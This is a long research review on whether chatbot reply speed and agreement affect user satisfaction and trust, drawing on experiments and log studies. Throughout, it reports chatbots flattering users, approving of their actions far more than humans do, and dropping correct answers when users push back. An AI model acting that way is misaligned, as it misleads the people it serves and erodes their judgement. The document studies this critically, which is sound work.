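The estimates for GPT-4-class models and for American users are not clearly different from zero. The GPT-4-class estimate matters because that group, which here includes the reasoning model o1, supplied 72% of the replies and is closer to today's chatbots than the GPT-3.5 group. The firm result is for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original free ChatGPT. People may be more willing to wait when they expect a better answer, but the data do not test that explanation.

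The pattern of losses also differed from compar:IA's, with most of the fall coming between the fastest and second-fastest tenths of replies. Compared with the fastest tenth, users were 1.4 points less likely to continue after replies in the second-fastest tenth and only 2.2 points less likely after those in the slowest. Since most of these replies took a few seconds, WildChat's users may have had a different idea of what counts as slow.

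Another problem is that many WildChat prompts may have come from programs rather than people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that 39% of conversations in the same release began with a template shared by at least 100 conversations. Many looked like automated bulk requests, for instance to label the names in financial texts, and the majority of the most common templates arrived in bursts after September 2024. Chen and colleagues removed internet addresses that started more than 50 conversations in a day. This filter would miss bulk traffic spread over many addresses, and the number of addresses jumped during the same bursts.

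Heavy automated use would tend to hide an effect of waiting, especially on first replies and on the newer models, because a program that sends one prompt and collects one reply doesn't get impatient. Continuation rates are consistent with this. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 41% of conversations in the original collection, which ended in May 2024, went beyond one exchange. In the larger release, users sent another message after only 17.6% of first replies.

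The human users were also unusual. The service was on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, even WildChat's occasional users used it for programming in 14.5% of their conversations and for creative writing in 21.6%, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% among occasional users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. People who use a chatbot for long pieces of work may be more patient than average, or they may be more irritated by delays because they experience so many.

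### Do users value quick replies?

The logs support the claim that some users give up after long waits, but not the broader claim that faster answers make a better impression. On compar:IA, nearly instant answers lost votes and did not detectably change whether visitors asked a second question. Among streamed answers, moderate differences in waiting time mattered little.

Users will also accept a delay that improves the result. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports a randomised trial on a property-search assistant in which a language model reordered the listings. This added an average of 4.2 seconds, yet the click rate on listings rose by 5.3%. Because the delay and the better listings came together, the trial cannot show how the delay alone affected clicks, only that the improvement outweighed any loss from waiting.

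In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced a router that sent some questions to a slower reasoning model, then withdrew it about four months later. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites an unnamed source who said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models were slow. This is one person's explanation of a commercial decision, and the router also changed the answers, so any drop in use may not have been due to the wait alone.

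It is also unclear how much a lost follow-up question matters. Congestion does not make answers more complete, so the drop on slow days is unlikely to come from users who already had what they needed. But some of the missing questions may have been idle, while others might have corrected a misunderstanding. To find out, Chen and colleagues suggest linking whether users continue a conversation to whether they succeed at their task.

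The results give developers reason to shorten very long waits and to test showing stored answers at a readable pace. They offer little support for adding artificial delays, which didn't detectably increase votes and may lead people to ask fewer questions. A higher rating alone wouldn't justify slowing a stored answer to reading speed, since the slower pace might help people follow the text or merely make the same text look better.

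## Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them?

People fairly consistently think better of a chatbot that agrees with them, while reply speed has a weak and uneven effect on their opinion. Four research groups published experiments in 2026 comparing agreeable chatbots with more critical ones, and in all four, people liked the agreeable ones better. The reason is less clear. People may enjoy flattery, dislike being contradicted, or respond to the warmer tone that often comes with agreement.

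### How often chatbots take the user's side

People already get a lot of agreement from ordinary chatbots. In March 2026 Cheng and colleagues published a longer version of their study in the journal *Science*, with an additional experiment. They gave 11 language models 11,587 prompts of three kinds:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong
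- 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work

The best-known result is that the models approved of users' actions "49% more often" than humans did. This could mean a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. On the advice requests, people approved in 39% of cases. An increase of 49% would bring that to 58%, while an increase of 49 percentage points would bring it to 88%.

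The 49% figure is a difference in percentage points. On the advice requests, the models approved in about 87% of cases, 48 points more often than people did. For the Reddit posts, the researchers chose only disputes in which the forum had voted against the person posting, so the human rate was 0%. The models approved in 51% of these cases, a difference that can't be expressed as a ratio because the human rate is zero. According to Stanford University (2026), the 49% is an average over these two sets of prompts, which is consistent with the midpoint of 48 and 51, 49.5.

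News reports have interpreted the number both as a difference in percentage points and as a relative increase. The Decoder reported that the models' approval rates were 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* described a chatbot as "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm the user's view. That wording understates the gap on advice requests, where the models approved more than twice as often as people did.

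But the 87% covers only replies that gave an explicit verdict. On the advice requests, models gave a median of 885 such replies out of 3,027, so most replies took no clear side.

The Reddit comparison also sets a strict standard for the models, because any disagreement with the forum's vote counts as excess approval, and an individual Reddit user would sometimes side with the poster too. Cheng and colleagues checked their results against the judgements of paid online workers, and the conclusion held. For the harmful and dishonest acts, the models approved in 47% of their explicit verdicts, but the researchers give no human rate for comparison.

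Some of the models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but newer ones can behave the same way. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on three sets of opinion questions with two possible answers each. Without special instructions, it chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time. A model that ignored the user's view would match it about 50% of the time.

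### How agreement changes people's ratings

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit users had voted against the poster in all four, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read one reply, which either supported them or agreed with the Reddit users. They then wrote a message to the other person and answered questions about the conflict and the reply.

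The first experiment, with 804 people, also varied the reply's tone, which was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. In the second, with 801 people, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. AI had written all the replies.

In the third experiment, which was closer to everyday use, 800 people each recalled a dispute from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, while the other disapproved.

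| Effect of agreement, in points on a scale from 1 to 7 | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
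| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

All of these differences were statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. Participants enjoyed the support and thought the chatbot giving it was more capable and more honest. The effects on people's ratings of the chatbot did not vary detectably with their demographics, personality or attitude to AI. In the first experiment, however, agreement had a larger effect on how right people felt if they had a positive attitude to AI.

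Agreement changed what people thought of themselves more than what they thought of the chatbot. In the live chats, it raised the quality rating by less than half a point but the feeling of being in the right by a full point. Both effects were smaller than in the experiment that used an imagined dispute and varied the tone. People probably have firmer opinions about a quarrel they lived through than about one they just read about.

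Participants also wrote messages to the other person, which give some evidence beyond ratings. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. Nobody would receive these messages, so apologising had no consequences. In the live-chat experiment the disputes were real, but the researchers measured only what people intended to do.

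The live chats also give weaker evidence that the supportive chatbot misled people. In the imagined disputes, the forum had voted that the user was in the wrong. Nobody had judged the real disputes, and Cheng and colleagues had deliberately asked for ambiguous, relatively minor ones. Some participants may have been in the right. If so, they were not mistaken to feel more certain, and they may not have owed an apology.

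The supportive replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which is worrying regardless of who was right. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main results, but it suggests that users received a narrower account of the dispute.

In the experiment that varied the supposed source, people preferred advice that they thought a human had written. They rated its quality 0.64 points higher than when the advice was labelled as AI, and gave its source 1.09 points more moral trust. But the label did not detectably change how much being agreed with affected their view of the dispute, so being more sceptical of AI evidently didn't protect them from its influence.

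### Does extra flattery win extra approval?

The live chats compared a chatbot about as agreeable as commercial ones with a disapproving one. A company deciding how its chatbot should behave also needs to know whether people would like an ordinary chatbot better if it flattered them more. Two experiments can help answer this because they included an unmodified chatbot.

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions. The objective version had instructions to judge claims on their merits, be respectful, and keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. The mildly sycophantic version affirmed the user first and raised concerns gently. The strongly sycophantic version had instructions never to tell users they were wrong.

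The researchers tested each version on general knowledge questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false answers. In the TruthfulQA test, a simulated user kept arguing for an incorrect answer after the model replied. Separately, 200 people each used one version, picked at random, to discuss three policies: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They then rated the chatbot on five-point scales.

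| Version | Accuracy on general knowledge | Accuracy after pushback | Objective version's respect rating, relative to this version | Objective version's satisfaction rating, relative to this version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | −0.71 | −0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | −0.81 | −0.52 |

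The instructions changed how easily the model gave up a correct answer, but its general knowledge scores stayed almost the same. The gap between versions depends heavily on how hard the user pushes. In a milder test, where the user only questioned the model's answer, the objective version wrongly changed its answer in 4.2% of cases and the strongly sycophantic version in 15.4%.

People rated the objective version lower for respect and satisfaction than each of the others. They also trusted it 0.52 points less than the default. But neither sycophantic version scored reliably higher than the default.

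This may partly be because the default version's ratings had little room to rise, averaging 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust. The default also flattered users without being told to. Naveed and Fain compared each version's feedback on the same piece of work with and without the user saying they "really like" it. Among the comparisons that showed a difference, the default's feedback was more positive with the comment in 94.7% of cases, compared with 91.6% and 90.4% for the two sycophantic versions.

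These results do not show that people knowingly prefer a less accurate chatbot. The accuracy scores come from tests with simulated users, while the ratings come from discussions of policy questions with no agreed right answer. Participants never saw the objective version keep a correct answer while another version switched to agree with the user. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they would need to measure accuracy and approval in the same conversations to find out whether people prefer an accurate chatbot or an agreeable one.

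For the same reason, the low ratings don't contradict the survey by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, in which people said they wanted truthfulness most. A person can want the truth and still give a low rating to a chatbot that argues about plastic bags, especially if nothing shows that the chatbot is right.

The rating for respect is particularly hard to interpret. Participants said how far they agreed that the chatbot had treated their viewpoint respectfully. Some may have disagreed because it was rude, and others simply because it criticised their viewpoint. The gap in overall satisfaction is slightly better evidence that participants enjoyed the conversation less.

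Participants became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the default, although the overall difference between versions was of borderline statistical significance after correction. People changed their opinion ratings about equally often with every version, in 36% to 39% of discussions. A chatbot that raises doubts without settling them may be less pleasant to talk to, even if the doubts are reasonable.

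Hall and Hart found a similar pattern in conversations about personal problems. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AI and human choice, describes their experiment, which appeared online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. The 438 participants each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behaviour.

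People who talked to the validating chatbot were more drawn to it, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. People liked the default chatbot about as much as the validating one, and thought about as hard about the problem when using it.

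Lee gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so readers can't tell whether liking fell more than in the other experiments. Lee's headline summary also overstates the findings by saying that people learned more from the challenging chatbot, when they only reported feeling that they had. As Lee notes later in the article, the experiment did not test whether anyone made a better decision.

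A user's longer replies don't necessarily show deeper thought. If a chatbot says that a user may be wrong about a partner, the user has to write more to answer the criticism, whether or not they reconsider. The extra effort might help them understand the problem, or they might use it to defend their original view more elaborately.

In Naveed and Fain's email-writing task, people who received feedback from the objective version added an average of 14.7 words to their drafts, compared with 8.9 for the default and 6.7 for the mildly sycophantic version. Only the difference between the objective and mildly sycophantic versions was reliable. The extra effort did not lead to detectably better emails, but the emails were short and most participants described their English as advanced, so there may have been little to improve.

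### Choosing between three chatbots

In the experiments described so far, each person saw only one version of the chatbot. Most of *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) concerns users' relationships with friends and family, but the last of its five experiments let people try several versions and tested which style they chose.

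The 500 participants, all in the United States, each described a personal situation they wanted advice on. They discussed it with three versions of GPT-4o, in three rounds of messages with each. The sycophantic version supported the user's views and reasoning, the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging version questioned the user's views. Participants knew the versions only as models A, B and C, and the order was random. At the end, they chose the one they would most like to keep talking to.

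The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, well above the 33.3% expected by chance. Neither the order in which people tried the three versions nor the topic they discussed made a detectable difference. The published test statistic implies that the other two versions split the remaining 227 choices 125 to 102, but it doesn't show which received more.

Participants also gave reasons for their choice. Those who preferred the sycophantic version were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, and more likely than those who preferred the challenging version to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. But they were no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often said its advice was the most objective.

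These reasons differ from the ratings that Cheng and colleagues collected. People who saw a single reply rated it higher in quality if it was supportive. But those who could compare three chatbots and chose the supportive one didn't especially credit it with better advice. Perhaps having alternatives helps people separate how a conversation feels from how much it helps. However, participants in the two experiments answered different questions, and some may have counted the pleasure of the conversation as part of "quality".

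Three rounds are also too few to find out whether the advice works. Someone deciding whether to leave a job can quickly tell which chatbot is the most sympathetic, but may need weeks to learn which gave the best advice. The choice was hypothetical too, because participants never had the longer conversation.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a chatbot's style is unlikely to solve sycophancy, since most will choose the sycophantic style. Most participants did, but 45.4% chose one of the other two. If ordinary chatbots already flatter everybody, letting users choose could give many of them less flattery than they get now. The larger obstacle may be getting people to try the alternatives, which everyone in the experiment had to do.

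### Agreement or tone

Critical replies are often colder than supportive ones, so people might be reacting to the tone rather than the disagreement. The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues addresses this most directly, because it presented both supportive and critical replies in both warm and machine-like tones. Some participants read a warm reply that disapproved of their behaviour, and others read a machine-like reply that supported them.

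A warm tone by itself did not reliably change people's ratings, nor did it change how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Agreement affected all three. People therefore rated a chatbot higher for agreeing and lower for disapproving, whether or not its tone was friendly.

Moral trust was a partial exception. Agreement raised it by 0.57 points less when the tone was warm than when it was machine-like, though the margin of error extended almost to zero. If the table's 0.61-point gain is for machine-like replies, as is usual in this kind of analysis, agreement in a warm tone hardly raised moral trust.

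Naveed and Fain's study cannot separate the effect of agreement from that of tone, which they list as a limitation. They also instructed their objective version to correct users directly, leave out unnecessary praise, keep its answers brief and point out flaws even when users had not asked about them. They instructed both sycophantic versions to be warm. Participants may have disliked the objective version because it disagreed, because it was curt or because it offered unrequested criticism.

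Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three of their chatbots the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. Because GPT-4o tended to support users even without being told to, the researchers had the model write each neutral reply and then remove any validating or affirming language in a second pass.

That step may have removed sympathy as well as approval. In the quarrel over the cancelled dinners, a filter that removes validating language could easily delete "two cancellations in a month must hurt", even though that sentence takes no side. Some of the 54.6% may therefore have wanted a chatbot that acknowledged their feelings, whether or not it agreed with them. This fits their most distinctive reason, which was that the chatbot had understood them best.

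A better test would keep the acknowledgement of the user's feelings the same and change only the judgement of what the user did. The warm, disapproving replies written for Cheng and colleagues' study come closest to this, but a reply can be warm and informal without recognising why a particular person is upset.

### A taste for flattery or a dislike of contradiction

If people rate a supportive chatbot 5.5 and a critical one 5, they may be raising their rating for the support, lowering it for the criticism, or both. Only a comparison with a neutral reply can show which. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, so their results fit any of these explanations. They had found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. If a user asks how to tell a friend that she isn't invited, a chatbot that only suggests wording seems to accept the decision.

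In both experiments with a default chatbot, making the chatbot more critical reduced liking, while making it more flattering had little effect. The default already agrees with users most of the time, so it is a poor stand-in for neutrality, and the results don't establish that people mainly dislike contradiction. They show that people don't reward flattery beyond the usual level, but not what would happen if a chatbot stopped flattering its users without starting to criticise them.

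The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is the best available test of whether people like being affirmed or only dislike being contradicted, because its neutral version did not contradict anyone. More than half of the participants still chose the sycophantic version, which suggests that people actively like being affirmed. If they had only wanted to avoid contradiction, they should have been about as happy with the neutral version.

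The split between the other two versions supports the same conclusion. If people had wanted above all to avoid criticism, they should have chosen the neutral version far more often than the challenging one, but the neutral version led by at most 125 to 102. However, first choices are only a rough guide to dislike. Many people who chose the sycophantic version may have liked the challenging one least, and these numbers would not show that.

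People also seem to judge agreeable and disagreeable chatbots by different standards. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. If people see agreement as fair and disagreement as biased, a critical chatbot loses approval for a reason separate from their enjoyment of flattery.

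Both motives therefore probably contribute. The four experiments would be consistent if approval rises as a chatbot goes from critical to neutral to as agreeable as an ordinary chatbot, then levels off. No single experiment has tested this whole range, and the studies used different models, topics and questions. But if this pattern holds, a developer would gain little by making an ordinary chatbot more flattering, and would risk lower ratings by making it less so.

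## Why does agreement win trust, and does it work when noticed?

Ratings show that people like agreeable chatbots, but not why. There are at least four possible reasons: people may apply social rules to machines, feel understood, like those who share their views, or infer that a source that agrees with them is competent.

Experiments with current chatbots best support the explanation that people trust agreeable chatbots because they feel understood. The evidence that people treat computers as people comes mostly from tests of much simpler programs, and a close repeat of the best-known experiment did not reproduce its result. There is good evidence that people like other people who share their opinions, but little direct evidence that this explains their trust in chatbots. Users may also treat agreement as a sign of competence, which makes sense mathematically, but the only direct evidence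 from chatbot users is a handful of comments.

The reason a user likes agreement affects how they react when they notice the flattery. Someone who trusts a chatbot because it seems competent should stop trusting it once they realise that it agrees with everybody, but someone who simply enjoys praise may go on enjoying it.

### Social rules for machines

In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argue that adults who respond to computers as if they were people make a mistake similar to one that preschool children make about television. When children see a bag of popcorn on the screen and an adult asks what would happen if she turned the set upside down, many say that the popcorn would spill.

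Their theory is called "computers are social actors", or CASA. Heyselaar (2023) summarises its reasoning in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. Human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures, mostly other people, showed rich social behaviour. A computer that praises a user's work therefore triggers an automatic reaction that evolved for dealing with people, even if the user knows it is a machine.

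To test the theory, researchers repeat an experiment on how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, did this with flattery. Their 41 participants worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, insincere praise or neutral feedback. Those who received insincere praise knew it was unrelated to how well they had done.

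Compared with people who received neutral feedback, those who received empty praise were still in a better mood, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of both the interaction and the computer. Sincere praise had similar effects. But each group had only about 14 people, too few to show that empty praise works as well as sincere praise.

Fogg and Nass also found that people return favours to computers. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (1997), participants gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different one.

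Later flattery experiments gave mixed support to the theory. *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) describes an earlier study by the same researchers in which flattery worked only on people with a lot of computer experience. These people tended to believe the computer was telling the truth, felt better after the flattery and thought the computer had performed better. Most people in the researchers' informal survey had expected experience to have the opposite effect.

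*How speech type and users' cognitive style affect social responses to computers* (2010) had participants play a trivia game with a computer that used either recorded human speech or a synthetic voice. Participants liked the human voice better, but it didn't make them more responsive to flattery. This fits poorly with the theory that people respond to computers socially, because a more human machine should trigger stronger social reactions.

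The most serious challenge is to the finding that people are polite to computers. In 1994 Nass and colleagues had students take a lesson and a test on a computer, which then praised its own teaching. Students who rated the computer on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6, while those who used another machine gave it 4.5. They seemed reluctant to criticise the computer directly. But the comparison involved only 20 people, and when Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132, both groups gave an average of 5.7.

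Heyselaar suggests that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new. That fits with desktop computers now being ordinary, but not with Johnson and Gardner's finding that flattery worked on experienced users. Heyselaar also acknowledges another explanation for the 2022 result, that participants may have been equally polite on both machines because people now assume that computers share information.

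*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts, but does not show, that chatbots could still trigger social reactions that desktop computers no longer do, because chatbots are newer and give richer social cues. Evidence from robots gives less reason to expect this, since people in *One size fits all* treated robots less considerately than they treat other people.

A person can enjoy a machine's praise without being polite to it. Politeness makes sense only if the machine has feelings to hurt, but Du and colleagues trace the appeal of flattery to people's wish to think well of themselves. That wish doesn't require the flatterer to be a person, so the failed politeness experiment is weak evidence about whether flattery works.

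The best evidence from current chatbots is indirect. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, labelling a reply as AI did not detectably weaken the influence of agreement. This suggests that agreement can influence people even when they don't think they are talking to a person, but it doesn't show that they are following social rules.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested friendliness more directly. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots based on GPT-4o. Two were warm and full of compliments, and two were neutral and professional. In each pair, one chatbot adopted the user's opinion and the other kept presenting both sides.

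People felt a stronger sense of human contact with the chatbots that gave compliments (4.10 against 3.56 on a seven-point scale), and those who felt it more strongly also trusted the chatbot more. This supports the idea that social cues matter. However, the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's manner, not people's sense of contact, so some other difference between people may explain the link with trust.

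### Feeling understood

The concept of perceived responsiveness comes from a 1988 theory of intimacy by the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver. They argued that two people grow closer when one reveals something personal and the other's reply makes that person feel understood. The theory was about people, but a chatbot can give the same kind of reply.

Ibrahim and colleagues first asked 228 people to describe a personal problem and rate how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. Another 391 people then discussed a problem with a chatbot that either affirmed their views or stayed neutral, and rated the support they received.

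The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Kind of support | How much more people wanted it from someone close than from AI | How much more the affirming chatbot gave than the neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
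| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information (advice, new perspectives) | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The affirming chatbot did best at the kinds of support that people mainly wanted from friends and family, but it did not seem more informative. This matches the reasons people gave for choosing it over the alternatives.

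Feeling understood also helps explain whom people turn to for advice. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those in the chatbot groups discussed personal topics with their chatbot every other day. People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the affirming chatbot than among those who used the neutral one.

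In a statistical analysis, feeling understood accounted for 59% of that difference, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and being in a better mood for 34%. The figures add up to more than 100% because the explanations overlap. Feeling more certain did not explain the difference. As in Sun and Wang's experiment, the researchers varied the chatbot but did not directly vary people's reactions, so these percentages are weaker evidence than the comparison between chatbots.

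People felt slightly better understood as the weeks went by, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Perhaps they learned to explain themselves better, or got used to confiding in it.

It is harder to tell whether people need agreement to feel this way or whether attention is enough. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a diary study of people who sought emotional support from AI, reports that the AI often complimented 16 of the participants. One had submitted a research proposal in very difficult circumstances. The AI called this "monumental", but it also acknowledged that the participant was unhappy with the proposal and had kept going through repeated setbacks.

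Those details could make a person feel understood even if they ignored the praise. The researchers think compliments may have comforted people, but no comparison group received the same attention without compliments. Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem if their neutral chatbot showed less sympathy as well as less agreement.

Being a machine still seems to be a disadvantage. Rehani and colleagues cite research in which the same AI-written reply made people feel differently depending on whether they thought it came from a human or an AI. But Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt understood even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

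### Shared opinions and ingratiation

In experiments that began in the 1960s, the psychologist Donn Byrne showed people a stranger's answers to an opinion questionnaire. The more opinions people shared with the stranger, the more they expected to like that person. Johnson and Gardner report that people also tend to prefer computers that resemble them, but this research is from around 2000, long before current chatbots.

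A chatbot may take a user's side only because the user stated an opinion first. A friend who opposes driverless cars usually opposed them before the conversation started, and will still oppose them tomorrow. Sun and Wang's adaptive chatbots began with a balanced overview, asked for the user's opinion and then argued for it, so the same chatbot could argue the opposite with the next user.

Users nonetheless reacted better to the adaptive chatbots than to the consistent ones, which kept giving both sides. Sun and Wang measured reactance, the irritation and urge to find fault that people feel when someone seems to be pushing them. It averaged 2.09 with the adaptive chatbots and 2.75 with the consistent ones. Even a balanced discussion evidently felt like pressure to some people.

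People who felt less reactance trusted the chatbot's ability more and intended more strongly to use it. Sun and Wang also report a link with affective trust, an emotional bond with the chatbot, but their figures for this link are consistent with no effect. The result is good evidence that people dislike disagreement from a chatbot, but it does not show that a shared belief draws them to it.

People also agree with each other to win favour, which psychologists call ingratiation. An employee who praises the boss's plan may want a promotion, and the boss may discount the praise for that reason. Colleagues who overhear it may laugh. Du and colleagues point out that a chatbot has no career to advance and usually talks to one person in private. Suspicion of the motive and embarrassment in front of others, which normally limit flattery, are therefore weaker.

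*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites research suggesting that users generally don't think AI praises them for strategic reasons. It also warns that praise can seem patronising or insincere when it exceeds what people expect. This makes it risky to apply the older research directly to chatbots. People may be less suspicious of a chatbot's flattery than of a salesperson's, but they can still find it excessive.

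### Agreement as evidence of competence

People need not be vain to trust a source because it agrees with them. In 2006 the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed that a reader who cannot check the news will reasonably think better of a newspaper that reports what the reader already expects. The same logic applies to a chatbot whose answers the user cannot check.

Suppose a user is 80% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question. She thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be an expert, which is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, which is right 50% of the time. The chatbot agrees with her.

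An expert would agree if both were right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or both were wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). That makes a 74% chance of agreement, compared with 50% for a guesser. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the probability that the chatbot is an expert:

(0.5 × 0.74) ÷ (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.50) ≈ 0.60

Her trust in the chatbot should rise from 50% to 60%, and her confidence in her own answer from 80% to about 90%, even though no one has checked whether the answer is correct. If the chatbot had disagreed, the same calculation would have lowered her trust in it to 34%.

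The calculation holds only if she really is right 80% of the time. If she is right about such questions only half the time, an expert would agree with her 50% of the time, as often as a guesser would, so she would learn nothing about the chatbot from its agreement. If she is right only 40% of the time, an expert would agree with her less often than a guesser would, so agreement should slightly reduce her trust. Overconfident people therefore give chatbots too much credit for agreeing with them.

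The reasoning also fails if the chatbot is a flatterer, which is just as likely to agree when the user is wrong as when she is right. She should then stay 80% sure of her answer. A user who doesn't consider this possibility will trust the chatbot more each time it agrees. The table compares her with a user who starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that the chatbot is an expert, 40% that it is a guesser and 20% that it is a flatterer. Both users are 80% sure of each answer.

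| Agreements in a row | Chance of an expert, if she ignores flattery | Chance of an expert, if she allows for flattery | Chance of a flatterer, if she allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 43% | 29% |
| 3 | 76% | 39% | 49% |
| 5 | 88% | 29% | 66% |

After seeing the same five replies agreeing with them, one user is almost certain that she has found an expert, while the other thinks she is probably dealing with a flatterer. A real expert would have disagreed sooner or later, because people who are 80% sure of their answers are sometimes wrong.

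The quickest way to tell an expert from a flatterer is to say something false on purpose. In this example, an expert would correct the false statement 90% of the time and a flatterer never would. Real chatbots are less consistent. One that corrects a mistake about a capital city may still take the user's side in a quarrel, so the test only shows how a chatbot responds to similar questions.

Some users seem to reason this way. Six of Sun and Wang's participants welcomed the chatbot's agreement, particularly when they thought their own arguments were sound. One doubted that the chatbot agreed because of its programming, although it had been instructed to adopt his view. He explained, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars".

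Cheng and colleagues found that agreement raised trust in a chatbot's capability, which also fits the idea that people infer competence from agreement. But agreement raised moral trust by about as much, and both could rise because people liked the chatbot more. A better experiment would vary how sure people are of their opinion before the chatbot replies. If people do infer competence from agreement, it should raise trust more among those who are surer.

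### Do people see through flattery?

Onlookers easily notice flattery from a chatbot. Rehani and colleagues had people read conversations in which a chatbot either flattered and agreed with a user or challenged them. On a five-point scale of sycophancy, readers rated the flattering chatbot 4.09 on average in one sample and 3.94 in another, and the challenging one 2.70 and 2.92.

The scale measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (fawning) and excitement separately. Readers' trust in the chatbot and their other opinions of it depended heavily on which of these qualities they saw.

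The table shows correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Each cell gives the results from the two samples.

| Opinion of the chatbot | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeable as a friend | 0.02, 0.05 | −0.20, −0.27 | 0.28, 0.31 |
| Would use it | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.29, 0.32 |
| Gives good information | −0.08, 0.00 | −0.27, −0.33 | 0.26, 0.26 |
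| Empathetic | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.09, −0.06 | 0.45, 0.45 |

Readers tended to like a chatbot less if they found it fawning and more if they found it enthusiastic. Agreement was linked to seeming more empathetic, but was otherwise barely related to their opinion of the chatbot. These are correlations, so people who already liked a chatbot may have described it as enthusiastic rather than fawning. Enthusiasm is also not very sycophantic in itself, and Rehani and colleagues suspect that it is the least essential of the three qualities.

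Cheng and colleagues' participants, who received the replies themselves or imagined doing so, trusted an agreeing chatbot more, whereas the onlookers in this study did not. The two studies used different chatbots and questions, but the contrast makes sense if people trust a chatbot for agreeing with *them*. An onlooker has no opinion at stake, so the agreement doesn't confirm that they are right.

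Flattery may also be harder to notice for the person being flattered. Rehani and colleagues suggest that when people think their own argument makes sense, agreement seems appropriate rather than sycophantic. This explanation fits novices who failed to notice sycophantic help with a technical problem.

### Friendliness and opinion-matching together

Sun and Wang's study of four chatbots helps show what makes people suspicious. After talking to their chatbot, participants rated its authenticity, based on whether it seemed artificial, insincere or pretending in order to please.

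| Authenticity, from 1 to 7 | Adopted the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

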